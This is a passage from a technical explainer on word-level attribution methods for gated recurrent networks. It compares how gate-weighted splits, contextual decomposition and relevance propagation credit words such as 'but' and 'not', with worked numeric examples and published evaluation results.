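Holding the gates fixed avoids these choices. A GRU's final state is then a weighted sum of its writes, with no products of variable factors to divide between steps. Several researchers have also argued that this is the right way to treat gates, mostly in work on relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backward through the network's operations. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) gives a gate no credit because the gate already determined how much information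 to keep when the network processed the text. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues add that the LSTM's designers meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

They also give a mathematical reason. A gate computed with the logistic function never quite reaches 0, so the product of a gate and its content is 0 only when the content is 0. If we explain the product by comparing it with the nearest point where it is 0, that point has the same gate value and zero content, which suggests crediting the content. This reasoning depends on measuring from 0, but to explain how "but" changed the prediction, we would more naturally compare its gate with a fully open one.

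Function words can receive credit even when gates are treated as constants. Arras, Osman and colleagues applied relevance propagation, with no credit for gates, to 213 two-word phrases such as "not good" that a bidirectional LSTM had classified as negative. On average, the negation contributed +2.5 to the negative class and the positive word −1.4. Relevance propagation also follows old content through the candidate, so a negation can receive credit for what it writes or for its influence on a later candidate. This addresses the problem that the reset gate exposes.

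But treating a gate's value as already fixed leaves out which word set it. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a case where this omission hides an essential event. In a simple game, a player moves left or right along a line, collecting coins that count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the total reward from the sequence of moves and events. In the game they show, the coins received credit whether or not gates had a share, but the moneybag received credit only when gates had one.

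The LSTM had stored the fact that the player had the moneybag and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. The moneybag therefore acted through a gate, much as "but" does in the GRU example. This solution was likely because the network was specially built so that its input gate depended only on the previous outputs and its candidate only on the current input. The experiment shows that a decisive input can act entirely through gates, but not how often this happens in ordinary text classifiers.

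Other results also make it hard to separate control from content. In their arithmetic tests, Arras and colleagues found that explanations that gave gates no credit became less accurate as they added memory cells to the LSTM. They suggest that the gates may have started to store the numbers. They also avoided explicit markers, the inputs that tell a network which numbers to use, because it is generally unclear how much credit a marker should get. The word "but" is hard to credit for the same reason, because it can determine what happens to the evidence without being evidence for either class.

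*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) explains predictions by Mamba, a newer recurrent design. It treats the factors that update Mamba's state as constants, but gives half the credit to a separate gate that multiplies the output. In tests that altered the input in order of attributed importance, this method scored 1.978 on film reviews, compared with 1.577 when the output gate got no credit (higher is better). On images, the scores were 4.715 and 3.592. These results support sharing credit with that gate, but they don't show that credit should be split equally in general.

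The gate-weighted split is reasonable for finding which words' content survived, provided the candidates don't carry much old content. But it can miss words that mattered, because it can give no credit to a word whose main effect is to make the network forget.

Transformer researchers have faced the same choice with attention, which controls how much information passes from one position in a text to another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain that their earlier method held attention patterns fixed to keep attribution linear. When a text mentioned Aunt Sally and later stopped after the word "Aunt", the method showed that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there. For many prompts, this omission made the explanations useless. Their newer method breaks each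 attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. It attributes each joint effect to the pair, so it doesn't have to divide the effect between the two features.

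## Methods that also divide up the gates

A gate's value depends on the current word, on the earlier words through the previous hidden state, and on a bias. If we split that value among these inputs, we can see which word closed the gate. Murdoch and colleagues did this for LSTMs with contextual decomposition, which keeps the joint effects of several words separate from each word's own score. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead uses a fixed rule to divide credit between a gate and the content it multiplies.

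### Splitting the state between a phrase and the rest

Contextual decomposition begins with the choice of a phrase, which can be a single word. The network then runs as usual, but at every step the method splits the cell state and the hidden state into two parts:

```
c_t = β'_t + γ'_t
h_t = β_t  + γ_t
```

The phrase part β comes from the phrase alone, and the remainder γ contains everything that involves something outside the phrase. Both start at zero. (This β is unrelated to Murdoch and Szlam's multiplicative factors.) After the last word, the phrase's score is W_c β_T, and the rest of the logit is W_c γ_T.

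Each step of the LSTM requires four operations:

1. Write each gate and the candidate as a sum with one term per input. For the forget gate, with L standing for an input's share of the gate's value:

```
f_t = L(W_fx x_t) + L(W_fh β_{t−1}) + L(W_fh γ_{t−1}) + L(b_f)
```

2. Substitute these sums into the cell update, c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t, and multiply out both products.
3. Add a term to the phrase part if both of its factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. Add every other term to the remainder. The current word counts as part of the phrase only if it lies within it.
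4. Split tanh(c_t) between the two parts of the cell state and multiply both by the whole output gate. Murdoch and colleagues could have divided the output gate too, but found that this did not improve the results.

Suppose an LSTM reads "fun but tedious" with the same numbers as the earlier GRU. "Fun" writes 0.8 to the cell. "But" writes nothing and has a forget gate of 0.1. "Tedious" writes −0.3 and has a forget gate of 0.5, which comes entirely from the bias. To keep the arithmetic simple, each write depends only on its own word, the output gate and class weight are both 1, and there is no final tanh.

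At "but", the forget gate has a bias of 2.2, and the word contributes −4.4. The bias alone would give a gate of 0.9, and the word lowers it to 0.1. The gate therefore splits into 0.9 from the bias and −0.8 from "but":

```
0.1 × 0.8 = (0.9 − 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.72 − 0.64
```

The 0.72 is a product of the bias and the content of "fun", so it belongs to "fun". The −0.64 involves both "fun" and "but", so it enters the phrase part only if the chosen phrase contains both words. If the phrase is either word alone, the −0.64 goes to the remainder. "Tedious" then halves both amounts.

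| What closes the gate at "but" | fun | but | tedious | Sum of word scores | Score of "fun but" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word (bias 2.2, word −4.4) | 0.36 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.26 |
| The bias (bias −2.2, word 0) | 0.04 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.26 | 0.04 | −0.26 |

The gate-weighted split gives 0.04, 0 and −0.30 for both networks. Contextual decomposition distinguishes them, because "fun" scores much higher on its own when another word erases it.

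In the first network, the word scores sum to 0.06, but the logit is −0.26. The difference of −0.32 is the joint effect of "fun" and "but", which neither word's score includes. It equals the effect of "but" found earlier by replacing the word with a zero vector. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* lists the full prediction score as the quantity that contextual decomposition distributes. The scores of a phrase and its remainder do add up to the full prediction score, but word scores computed one at a time need not.

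### Averaging over orders

The remaining question is how to calculate L, an input's share of a gate or a tanh. The cell decomposition added the pieces in reading order, which gave two equal pieces of size 1 shares of 0.76 and 0.20. The inputs to a gate have no natural order, so Murdoch and colleagues average over all of them. For a tanh with two inputs, y_1 and y_2, the share of y_1 is:

```
L(y_1) = ½ [ tanh(y_1) − tanh(0) ]  +  ½ [ tanh(y_1 + y_2) − tanh(y_2) ]
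```

The first bracket is the effect of y_1 when it comes first, and the second is its effect when it comes last. With both inputs equal to 1, y_1 gets ½(0.76 + 0.20) = 0.48, and y_2 gets the same. The two shares still sum to tanh(2) = 0.96. They are Shapley values for the inputs of a single function, and they are quick to compute because no function in the method has more than four inputs.

Murdoch and colleagues make an exception for biases, averaging only over orders that start with the bias, because this gave better results. This is how the forget gate in the example split into 0.9 and −0.8. If the word came first, it would lower the gate from 0.5, its value for a zero input, to 0.01, and the bias would then raise it to 0.10. Averaging the two orders, and counting the initial 0.5 as part of the bias's share, gives 0.74 for the bias and −0.64 for "but". The score of "fun" would then be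 0.30 instead of 0.36.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, object that putting the bias first gives it too large a contribution, and average over all orders instead. They tested whether an LSTM that predicts the next word could still choose between singular and plural verbs when they counted only the subject's contribution and left out its interactions with the biases. For singular subjects in simple sentences, it chose correctly 7.7% of the time with biases first and about 70% of the time with all orders. Their main conclusions were the same with both methods.

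### Interaction scores

Contextual decomposition can give a phrase a score that differs from the sum of its words' scores, and this difference is called the interaction. For "fun but" in the first network, the interaction is 0.04 − 0.36 − 0 = −0.32.

The same calculation can detect negation. Suppose "not" leaves a trace in one dimension of the hidden state, and this trace affects what "dislike" writes to another. The candidate at "dislike" is 0.4, the sum of −0.4 from "dislike" and 0.8 from "not". The input gate is 0.9, of which 0.1 comes from the bias and 0.8 from "dislike". Multiplying out the write of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 gives four terms:

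| | Candidate part from "dislike" (−0.4) | Candidate part from "not" (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate part from the bias (0.1) | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gate part from "dislike" (0.8) | −0.32 | 0.64 |

"Dislike" scores −0.36, the sum of the left column. "Not" scores 0.08, and "not dislike" scores 0.36, the sum of all four terms. The interaction is 0.64, because "not" supplies positive content and "dislike" opens the gate that admits it. As a reader would expect, the word "dislike" scores negative and the phrase "not dislike" scores positive. The gate-weighted split would assign the whole write of 0.36 to "dislike".

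Murdoch and colleagues calculated interactions for negated phrases in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", and found that the scores distinguished positive phrases from negative ones. Of the other methods they compared, only erasing words could produce interaction scores. Because β_T is a vector, they could also look for phrases that affect the network in similar ways. The nearest neighbors of "not bad" included "never dull" and "n't drag".

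### Which terms belong to the phrase?

An interaction score depends on the rule that assigns the terms. Jumelet and colleagues count 15 terms when each gate and the candidate have three parts (phrase, outside words and bias) and the old cell state has two. Multiplying the forget gate by the old cell state gives 3 × 2 = 6 terms, and multiplying the input gate by the candidate gives 3 × 3 = 9. Contextual decomposition assigns only five of the 15 to the phrase.

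They argue that this discards relevant information. In a sentence beginning "The keys on the table are", the subject "keys" determines the verb's form, and the words between them determine when the network should use that information. If an outside word affects a gate that carries the subject's content, contextual decomposition moves the resulting term to the remainder.

Jumelet and colleagues therefore developed a generalized version in which researchers choose which terms count toward a phrase's contribution. In their main analysis, they credit the phrase with its own content even when words outside it affect the gate, but they don't credit it with outside content when the phrase affects the gate. They also divide up the output gate.

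This generalized rule assigns the −0.64 at "but" to "fun", whose score falls from 0.36 to 0.04, its gate-weighted share. No separate interaction between "fun" and "but" remains. The original rule starts from the same terms but keeps this joint effect separate instead of assigning it to the word whose content the network lost.

The generalized version can also treat the biases as the phrase. Using it this way, Jumelet and colleagues found that their network defaulted to singular verbs and masculine pronouns, and that these defaults were largely encoded in its biases. The network predicted a plural verb or a feminine pronoun only when the words provided evidence for one.

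In *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) added the phrase part and the remainder and found that the sum differed from the true logits by less than 0.001% on average. This is only another completeness check, because the parts add up exactly by construction, apart from rounding. Saphra and Lopez warn that it misses errors in how the method divides credit between the phrase and its interactions. Changing only the words outside the phrase can alter the phrase part, although the change should mostly affect the remainder.

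They nevertheless use these interactions to study how LSTMs combine words. Their measure, decompositional interdependence, is the length of the interaction vector divided by the length of the vector for both words or phrases together:

```
DI(A, B) = ‖ β(A and B) − β(A) − β(B) ‖ / ‖ β(A and B) ‖
```

For "not" and "dislike" in the example, the measure would be 0.64 / 0.36 ≈ 1.8. A value of 0 means the contributions add up. The measure has no sign and isn't tied to a class, so it shows how strongly two words interact but not which prediction they favor. Saphra and Lopez found that it tended to be higher for words with a close grammatical relationship, even among pairs the same number of words apart.

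*Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, says that LSTMs behave roughly linearly on natural text. If so, the order of the inputs should have little effect on how a gate is split. How joint terms are assigned would still matter, because multiplying a gate by its content produces them even when both are linear.

### The same phrase in different contexts

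Jin and colleagues trace the problem to the formula for splitting an activation function. The share given to one input, y_1, depends on the other input, y_2, so a phrase's score depends on the words around it even though it is supposed to measure the phrase alone. With tanh, for example, an input of 1 gets a share of 0.76 when the other input is 0, but 0.48 when the other input is 1 and 0.38 when it is 3.

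A later variant, agglomerative contextual decomposition, splits activation functions differently, giving the phrase the function's value for the phrase part alone. With a tanh, a phrase part of 1 always gives 0.76. But this variant divides biases in proportion to the sizes of the phrase part and the remainder, so the phrase's share still depends on the context. If the bias is 0.4 and the phrase part is 1, the phrase gets 0.2 when the remainder is 1 and 0.1 when it is 3.

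As mentioned earlier, Jin and colleagues average over different surrounding words. They generate these words with a language model that they train on the classifier's training data. Their sampling and contextual decomposition algorithm records the total input h to each activation function for every sampled text. With E standing for the average over the samples, the new phrase part is:

```
for an activation function σ:    E[ σ(h) − σ(h − β) ]
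for a product of two factors:    E[ (β_1 + γ_1) ⊙ (β_2 + γ_2) − γ_1 ⊙ γ_2 ]
```

Both lines measure how much the output changes when the phrase part is removed. The second also credits the phrase with joint terms that contextual decomposition would move to the remainder, which changes how the method treats gates. Their other algorithm, sampling and occlusion, skips the decomposition and replaces the phrase with padding in each sampled text. In their main experiments, they drew 20 samples and replaced 10 words near the phrase. The scores are therefore approximately independent of nearby words, but not of more distant ones.

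Averaging also measures a word's usual contribution in the network rather than its contribution in the sentence being explained. Suppose that one sampled text in four has "but" after "fun", and that the forget gate at that position is 0.9 in the other three. If all else stays the same, "fun" contributes 0.04 in the first case and 0.36 in the others, for an average of 0.28. In the actual sentence, where "but" follows "fun", it contributes only 0.04. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes their method partly a global explanation, one that describes a model's general behavior. The method provides a better baseline for measuring interactions, but a worse account of which content reached this particular prediction.

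### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the logit, using a rule for each kind of operation. At a weighted sum, it credits each input in proportion to the amount that input added. At an activation function such as tanh, it passes the credit through unchanged. It needs another rule for the product of a gate and a signal, such as the input gate times the candidate.

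Arras and colleagues compare four rules in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. If the gate is 0.9 and the candidate is −0.6, their product is −0.54. Suppose the credit to divide is also −0.54:

| Rule | Gate's fraction of the credit | Gate | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | 0 | −0.54 |
| Proportional | gate / (gate + candidate) | −1.62 | +1.08 |
| Proportional to absolute values | same formula, ignoring signs | −0.32 | −0.22 |
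| Half and half | ½ | −0.27 | −0.27 |

The proportional rule gives positive credit to a negative candidate. It also divides by the sum of two numbers that the network multiplies. When these numbers have opposite signs, their sum can be close to 0, which makes the shares very large. Adding a small constant to the denominator limits their size. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues used a constant of 0.001 for the other rules but needed 0.2 to keep the proportional rule stable.

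They prefer the signal-takes-all rule for standard LSTMs. Their argument, given earlier, depends on the candidate passing through a tanh, which can be 0. They note that a different rule would be appropriate if both factors used the logistic function. Arjona-Medina and colleagues used the proportional and half-and-half rules with their adapted LSTM.

The signal-takes-all rule is equivalent to holding the gate fixed. We can see this with Gradient × Input, a method that multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input:

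```
gate held fixed:     candidate −0.54,    gate  0          total −0.54
gate free to vary:   candidate −0.54,    gate −0.54       total −1.08
```

With the gate fixed, the slope with respect to the candidate is 0.9, so the candidate gets 0.9 × (−0.6) = −0.54, the whole product. If the gate can vary too, the gate also gets the whole product, and the total is twice what it should be. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found this doubling at Mamba's output gate and corrected it by treating half of the product as a constant, which is equivalent to the half-and-half rule.

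Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that treating a transformer's attention weights as constants is the same as applying the signal-takes-all rule. A newer variant, AttnLRP, uses the half-and-half rule so that credit can also reach the computations that set the attention weights.

In an LSTM, LRP with the signal-takes-all rule applies the same forget-gate discount as the gate-weighted split, but divides tanh(c_T) among the surviving pieces in proportion to their values. Two pieces of 1 therefore get 0.48 each, whatever their order. In the earlier example, where "great" wrote 2 and two neutral tokens each halved it, "great" gets the whole 0.46, whereas REAT assigned almost half to the neutral tokens. But proportional division can inflate the shares of pieces that nearly cancel. Pieces of 3 and −2.9 get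 shares of 2.99 and −2.89, although erasing the first would change the tanh by only 1.09. Averaging over orders gives more moderate shares of 1.04 and −0.94.

LRP also traces old content through the candidate, so it corrects the error in the reset-gate example. The gate-weighted split gave the first word a contribution of 0 at all three reset-gate values. LRP with the signal-takes-all rule gives it 0.92, 0.66 and 0, which exactly match the effects of deleting the word.

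If the second word also supplies an input of 1.0, the candidate becomes tanh(1.6 + 1.0) = 0.99. LRP divides this in proportion to the inputs, giving 0.61 to the old content and 0.38 to the new word. Averaging over the orders in which the inputs can be added gives 0.57 and 0.41. Each method supplies the extra principle this case required, and the results here are similar.

LRP has two other limits. Under the signal-take-all rule, the shares for "fun but tedious" are again 0.04, 0 and −0.30, so "but" gets no credit. Biases also receive some of the credit, so the word scores sum to the logit only in a network without biases. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to check that an implementation is correct.

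### Cost

The gate-weighted split usually needs only one forward pass, as Du and colleagues point out. LRP needs a forward and a backward pass. Contextual decomposition needs a separate forward pass for each word or phrase, so scoring every word costs about as much as measuring every deletion effect. For a 40-word text:

| Method | Passes to score every word | Recurrent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gate-weighted split | 1 forward | 40 |
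| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 80 |
| Contextual decomposition | 40 forward | 1,600 |
| Sampling and occlusion, 20 samples per word | 1,600 forward | 64,000 |

The count in the last row includes two passes per sample, one with the word and one without it, but not the computation needed to generate the samples. A 40-word text contains 820 phrases of consecutive words, counting single words. The gate-weighted split can score them all by adding word scores, while contextual decomposition needs one pass for each. Murdoch and colleagues limited their analysis of Yelp reviews to texts of at most 40 words for computational reasons.

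Contextual decomposition is also harder to apply to other designs. Arras and colleagues noted in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that researchers had extended it to convolutional networks, but that it was not yet clear how to compute it for recurrent networks other than the LSTM. By contrast, researchers had already applied LRP to GRUs.

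## What the experiments show

Nobody knows how much each word truly contributes to a trained sentence classifier's prediction, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. Between 2017 and 2020, they built classifiers from high-scoring phrases, deleted high-scoring parts of texts, compared scores with human judgments, and applied the methods to artificial tasks with known answers. Methods that accounted for later gates usually did better than those that ignored them, but the ranking changed from test to test.

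### Classifiers built from phrases

If a method finds the phrases that an LSTM relies on, a list of those phrases should come close to reproducing the LSTM's answers. Murdoch and Szlam ranked phrases by how strongly they favored one class over the other, averaged over all their occurrences. To classify a text, they looked for each phrase in order, starting from the top of the list, and took the class of the first one they found. They used Yelp reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and WikiMovies, a collection of questions about films paired with Wikipedia articles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

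| Source of the rules | Yelp | Treebank | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell decomposition | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Cell-difference scores | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |
| The LSTM itself | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |

Murdoch and Szlam write that cell decomposition "equals or outperforms" the cell-difference scores in the two sentiment tests, but it did slightly worse on the Treebank. Murdoch repeated both the numbers and the statement in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* (2019). The Treebank gap is about 22 of 1,821 test texts and could easily be chance. The Yelp gap of 5.3 points is about 2,000 of 38,000 texts, so it is much stronger evidence for taking the forget gates into account.

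The WikiMovies results vary with the type of question. When a question asked for a film by a given actor, director or writer, all three methods scored within two points of each other, probably because the title opens each article and the network has little to forget before reaching the answer. When a question asked for a film's genre, cell decomposition got 65% right, cell differences 42% and gradients 21%. Distance from the start of the article can't explain all of this. In Murdoch and Szlam's printed examples, the genre comes within a few words of the title and the director's name comes later, yet the two cell methods scored 86% and 85% on questions about directors.

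The test also measures accuracy against the correct answers, not agreement with the LSTM, so a rule's correct answer counts in its favor even where the LSTM is wrong. A fixed list of phrases can fail even if every score is accurate. "Witty dialogue" is a reasonable sign of a favorable review, but one reviewer used it to describe a classic that a film had treated with a "baffling casual approach". The LSTM classified this review correctly and the rules did not. Averaging over occurrences may also hide errors in individual sentences, whose predictions a per-word split is supposed to explain.

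### Deleting half of a "but" sentence

Du and colleagues compared the naive and gate-weighted splits directly. They took 142 Treebank texts that join two sentences with "but", used each method to find the higher-scoring sentence, and deleted it. A faithful method should choose the sentence whose removal most reduces the probability of the class being explained. The average reductions were:

| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
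|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-weighted split (REAT) | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Naive split | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

The gate-weighted split did best with all three networks. Each text has only two sentences, so two methods can differ only when they choose different sentences, and each such difference changes the reduction by at most 1. For the GRU, the gap of 0.098 between the naive and gate-weighted splits adds up to 13.9 over 142 texts, so the gate-weighted split must have made the better choice in at least 14 of them. The minimum is 16 for the LSTM and 12 for the bidirectional GRU. By the same calculation, the gate-weighted split's lead over Gradient × Input on the GRU could come from as few as two texts.

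Gradient size is an odd method to compare against, because it has no sign and can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Adding up these sizes also tends to favor the longer sentence. The method still beat the naive split on the GRU and the LSTM, so a comparison with always deleting the longer sentence, or always deleting the one after "but", would have been useful. Du and colleagues also left out contextual decomposition and relevance propagation, which other researchers had already applied to LSTMs. Their results therefore support the gate-weighted split over the naive one, but don't show that it beats the strongest alternatives.

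The naive split's mistakes come from the opening sentence, because its score there doesn't account for what the network later forgets. Deletion might still seem to favor this split, because in a one-directional network its score for everything from "but" onward equals the effect of deleting those words.

For example, let each score be the difference between the logits of the predicted class and the other class. Suppose the opening sentence would score 0.6 alone and the closing one 1.0 alone. If the network forgets the opening sentence completely, the whole text also scores 1.0:

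| | Naive score | Gate-weighted score | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| From "but" onward | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The naive split ranks the opening sentence higher, even though deleting that sentence changes nothing. The gate-weighted split ranks the two sentences correctly, although its score of 1.0 is much further from the deletion effect than the naive score of 0.4. The test checks only the ranking, not the size of the scores.

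Both sentences in this example favor the predicted class. When they disagree, the naive split usually chooses correctly. If the opening sentence scores −0.6 alone and the whole text 1.0, the naive scores are −0.6 and 1.6, which correctly point to the closing sentence. If the opening sentence scores 0.6 and an opposing one lowers the total to 0.2, the scores are 0.6 and −0.4, which correctly point to the opening sentence. In one-directional networks, most of the naive split's errors should therefore come from texts whose two sentences favor the same class. Sentences with "but" seem a natural test of how networks handle contrast, but a clear contrast makes the choice easy for the naive split. (Du and colleagues scored only one class's logit. In a similar two-class LSTM, Murdoch and colleagues found that the difference between the two classes' scores was essentially the same as either score,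 up to a factor of two.)

### Agreement with word lists and linear models

Du and colleagues also checked whether the scores matched people's judgments of individual words. They selected 78 Treebank texts and 99 Yelp texts that contained adjectives from published lists of both positive and negative words. A method succeeded on a text if it gave the positive words higher scores for the "positive" class than the negative words. The success rates, in percent, were:

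| Data and network | Naive split | Gate-weighted split | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank, GRU | 79.5 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Treebank, LSTM | 87.2 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| Treebank, bidirectional GRU | 92.3 | 88.5 | 85.9 |
| Yelp, GRU | 55.6 | 87.9 | 84.8 |
| Yelp, LSTM | 83.8 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Yelp, bidirectional GRU | 86.9 | 92.9 | 90.9 |

The gate-weighted split succeeded 42 more times than the naive split, out of 531 attempts. The Yelp GRU accounts for 32 of those 42, and the naive split did little better than guessing there. In the other five comparisons, the two splits differed by at most six texts, and the naive split led by three on the Treebank's bidirectional GRU.

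This test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. The three networks misclassified 18–20% of the Treebank test texts, and a method can lose a point for accurately explaining a mistake, such as the LSTM's response to "terribly charismatic".

Murdoch and colleagues also compared the scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression that ignores word order. They argue that such coefficients are a widely accepted measure of importance when the linear model is accurate enough. On the Treebank, their regression classified 83.2% of texts correctly, compared with 87.2% for the LSTM. They also tested longer phrases, using reviews in which a phrase making up one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment from the whole. Positive phrases should score higher than negative ones, so they measured the separation with a statistic from 0 to 1, where 1 means every positive phrase scored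 higher than every negative one.

| Method | Correlation with linear model, Treebank | Correlation with linear model, Yelp | Separation of long phrases, Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Erasing words | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

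Cell decomposition had the highest correlation on Yelp and the lowest separation on the Treebank. The difference in data doesn't fully explain this, because cell decomposition also failed a similar phrase test on Yelp. For that test, Murdoch and colleagues looked for short phrases whose parts differ in sentiment, such as "used to be my favorite", where "favorite" is positive but the phrase is negative. For every method except contextual decomposition, the scores of positive and negative parts had nearly identical distributions.

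In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras and colleagues object to using the linear model as a standard. An LSTM can use word order and context, which a bag-of-words model can't, so a faithful score for the LSTM may differ from the linear coefficient. If "favorite" lowers the LSTM's output after "used to be", an explanation that agrees with the linear model would be wrong. They raise the same problem with phrase labels, because people judged each phrase without the rest of the sentence.

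In the separation test, if a network forgets a favorable opening before it reaches an unfavorable ending, the opening's gate-weighted score should be near zero, even though people would call the opening positive. The test didn't include the naive split, which ignores forgetting and gives such openings the score they would have alone. It would probably do well on them, and could therefore beat the gate-weighted split.

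Forgetting doesn't explain all of cell decomposition's failure. It would move scores toward zero, but Murdoch and colleagues found that negative phrases scored higher than positive ones. Each phrase in this test came from a review of the opposite sentiment, so we would expect this reversal if a phrase's score reflected the verdict on the whole review. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that earlier methods mix document-level information into their scores. Cell decomposition can do this because what the LSTM writes at each word also depends on the words before it.

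### Finding the source of a prediction

Poerner and colleagues tested the gate-weighted split on many more texts, using their own version for GRUs and cell decomposition for LSTMs. They wanted to avoid human labels and the broken grammar that deleting words causes. In one test, they shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them ten at a time, and had the network classify each resulting text. A method succeeded if its highest-scoring word came from a document of the predicted class. They ran this test on Yelp reviews and on posts from 20 online newsgroups.

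In another test, networks read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. For correct predictions, the highest-scoring word should be the verb's subject, as "children" is in "the children with the telescope are home". This test used about 1.4 million sentences. For comparison, Poerner and colleagues also used a small set of newsgroup posts in which people had marked the relevant words. The percentages below compare the gate-weighted methods with LRP, which gave no credit to gates:

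| Test | GRU, gate-weighted split | GRU, LRP | LSTM, cell decomposition | LSTM, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Yelp reviews | 79 | 92 | 92 | 91 |
| Mixed newsgroup posts | 75 | 82 | 77 | 79 |
| Words marked by people | 54 | 85 | 72 | 74 |
| Subject of the verb | 84 | 90 | 86 | 86 |

Choosing a word at random would succeed about 70% of the time on the mixed Yelp reviews, because there are only two classes, but at most 27% on the other tests.

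On LSTMs, cell decomposition was within two points of LRP in every row. On GRUs, the gate-weighted split was 6 to 31 points behind. Poerner and colleagues suggest that this is because the method follows only the additive route from one state to the next and misses information that passes through the candidate. This is the same error as in the reset-gate example, and these results suggest that in GRUs it can be large enough to matter in practice. Poerner and colleagues recommend against using the decomposition method for this reason.

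Poerner and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Du and colleagues, who found that the gate-weighted split beat Gradient × Input on every GRU. In the first three of Poerner and colleagues' tests, a version of Gradient × Input based on the logit did better than the gate-weighted split, scoring 88%, 79% and 80%. The gate-weighted split was ahead only in finding the verb's subject, by 84% to 81%. Finding the single most important word in ten sentences is a harder test than choosing between two sentences. But Poerner and colleagues used thousands of mixed documents, so their results are stronger evidence than a test with 142 texts.

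Their standard of success is also imperfect. A favorable review can contain unfavorable sentences, and the subject isn't always the only clue to a verb's number. For example, "few" in "few if any events in history" is a reasonable sign that the verb will be plural. They argue that such exceptions affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods. They did not test the naive split, so only Du and colleagues compared it directly with the gate-weighted split.

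### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues avoided the problem of imperfect standards by training LSTMs on arithmetic. At every step, the network receives a number in one of two slots and a zero in the other. Exactly two numbers in each sequence appear in the relevant slot, and the network has to add them or subtract the later one from the earlier one. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, their correct contributions are 0.7 and 0.6 for addition, and 0.7 and −0.6 for subtraction. All other numbers should contribute 0.

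Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single memory cell, on sequences of 4 to 10 steps. All remained very accurate on test sequences of 13 and 14 steps. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each of the two relevant numbers and its score. For subtraction, the correct correlations are 100% and −100%.

| Method | Addition, earlier and later number | Subtraction, earlier and later number | Share of credit on the two numbers, subtraction |
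|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 100%, 100% | 98.5%, −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Gradient × Input | 100%, 100% | 97.9%, −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Setting inputs to zero | 100%, 100% | 99.0%, −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 100%, 100% | −25.9%, −50.0% | 49.4% |
| LRP, half and half | 29.0%, 51.5% | 7.7%, −28.9% | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8%, 10.1% | 3.1%, −8.4% | 15.0% |

Addition is easy because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so the network can act as an accumulator. An accumulator can't subtract, because 0.7 followed by 0.6 should give 0.1, while 0.6 followed by 0.7 should give −0.1. To subtract, the network has to treat the same number differently depending on whether another relevant number came before it. It also has to ignore all the numbers in the other slot.

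One way to do this with a single cell is to let the gates choose between keeping the old value and replacing it. When a number is in the irrelevant slot, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so nothing changes. When a number is in the relevant slot, the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1, so the candidate replaces the old value. Without the tanhs, and with an output gate of 1, the candidate could be:

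```
candidate = −(current number + old state)

after 0.7:    −(0.7 + 0)   = −0.7
after 0.6:    −(0.6 − 0.7) =  0.1
```

Reversing the order gives −0.1, the correct result. Without gates, the irrelevant steps would also reverse the sign of the stored number.

Arras and colleagues didn't apply the naive split, cell decomposition or REAT to their networks, but we can calculate the shares for this invented solution. For contextual decomposition, we assume that when the network reads 0.6, the bias contributes 0.9 to the forget gate and 0.1 to the input gate, and the number contributes −0.9 to the forget gate and 0.9 to the input gate.

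| Method | Share of 0.7 | Share of 0.6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct contributions | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Naive split | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gate-weighted split | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
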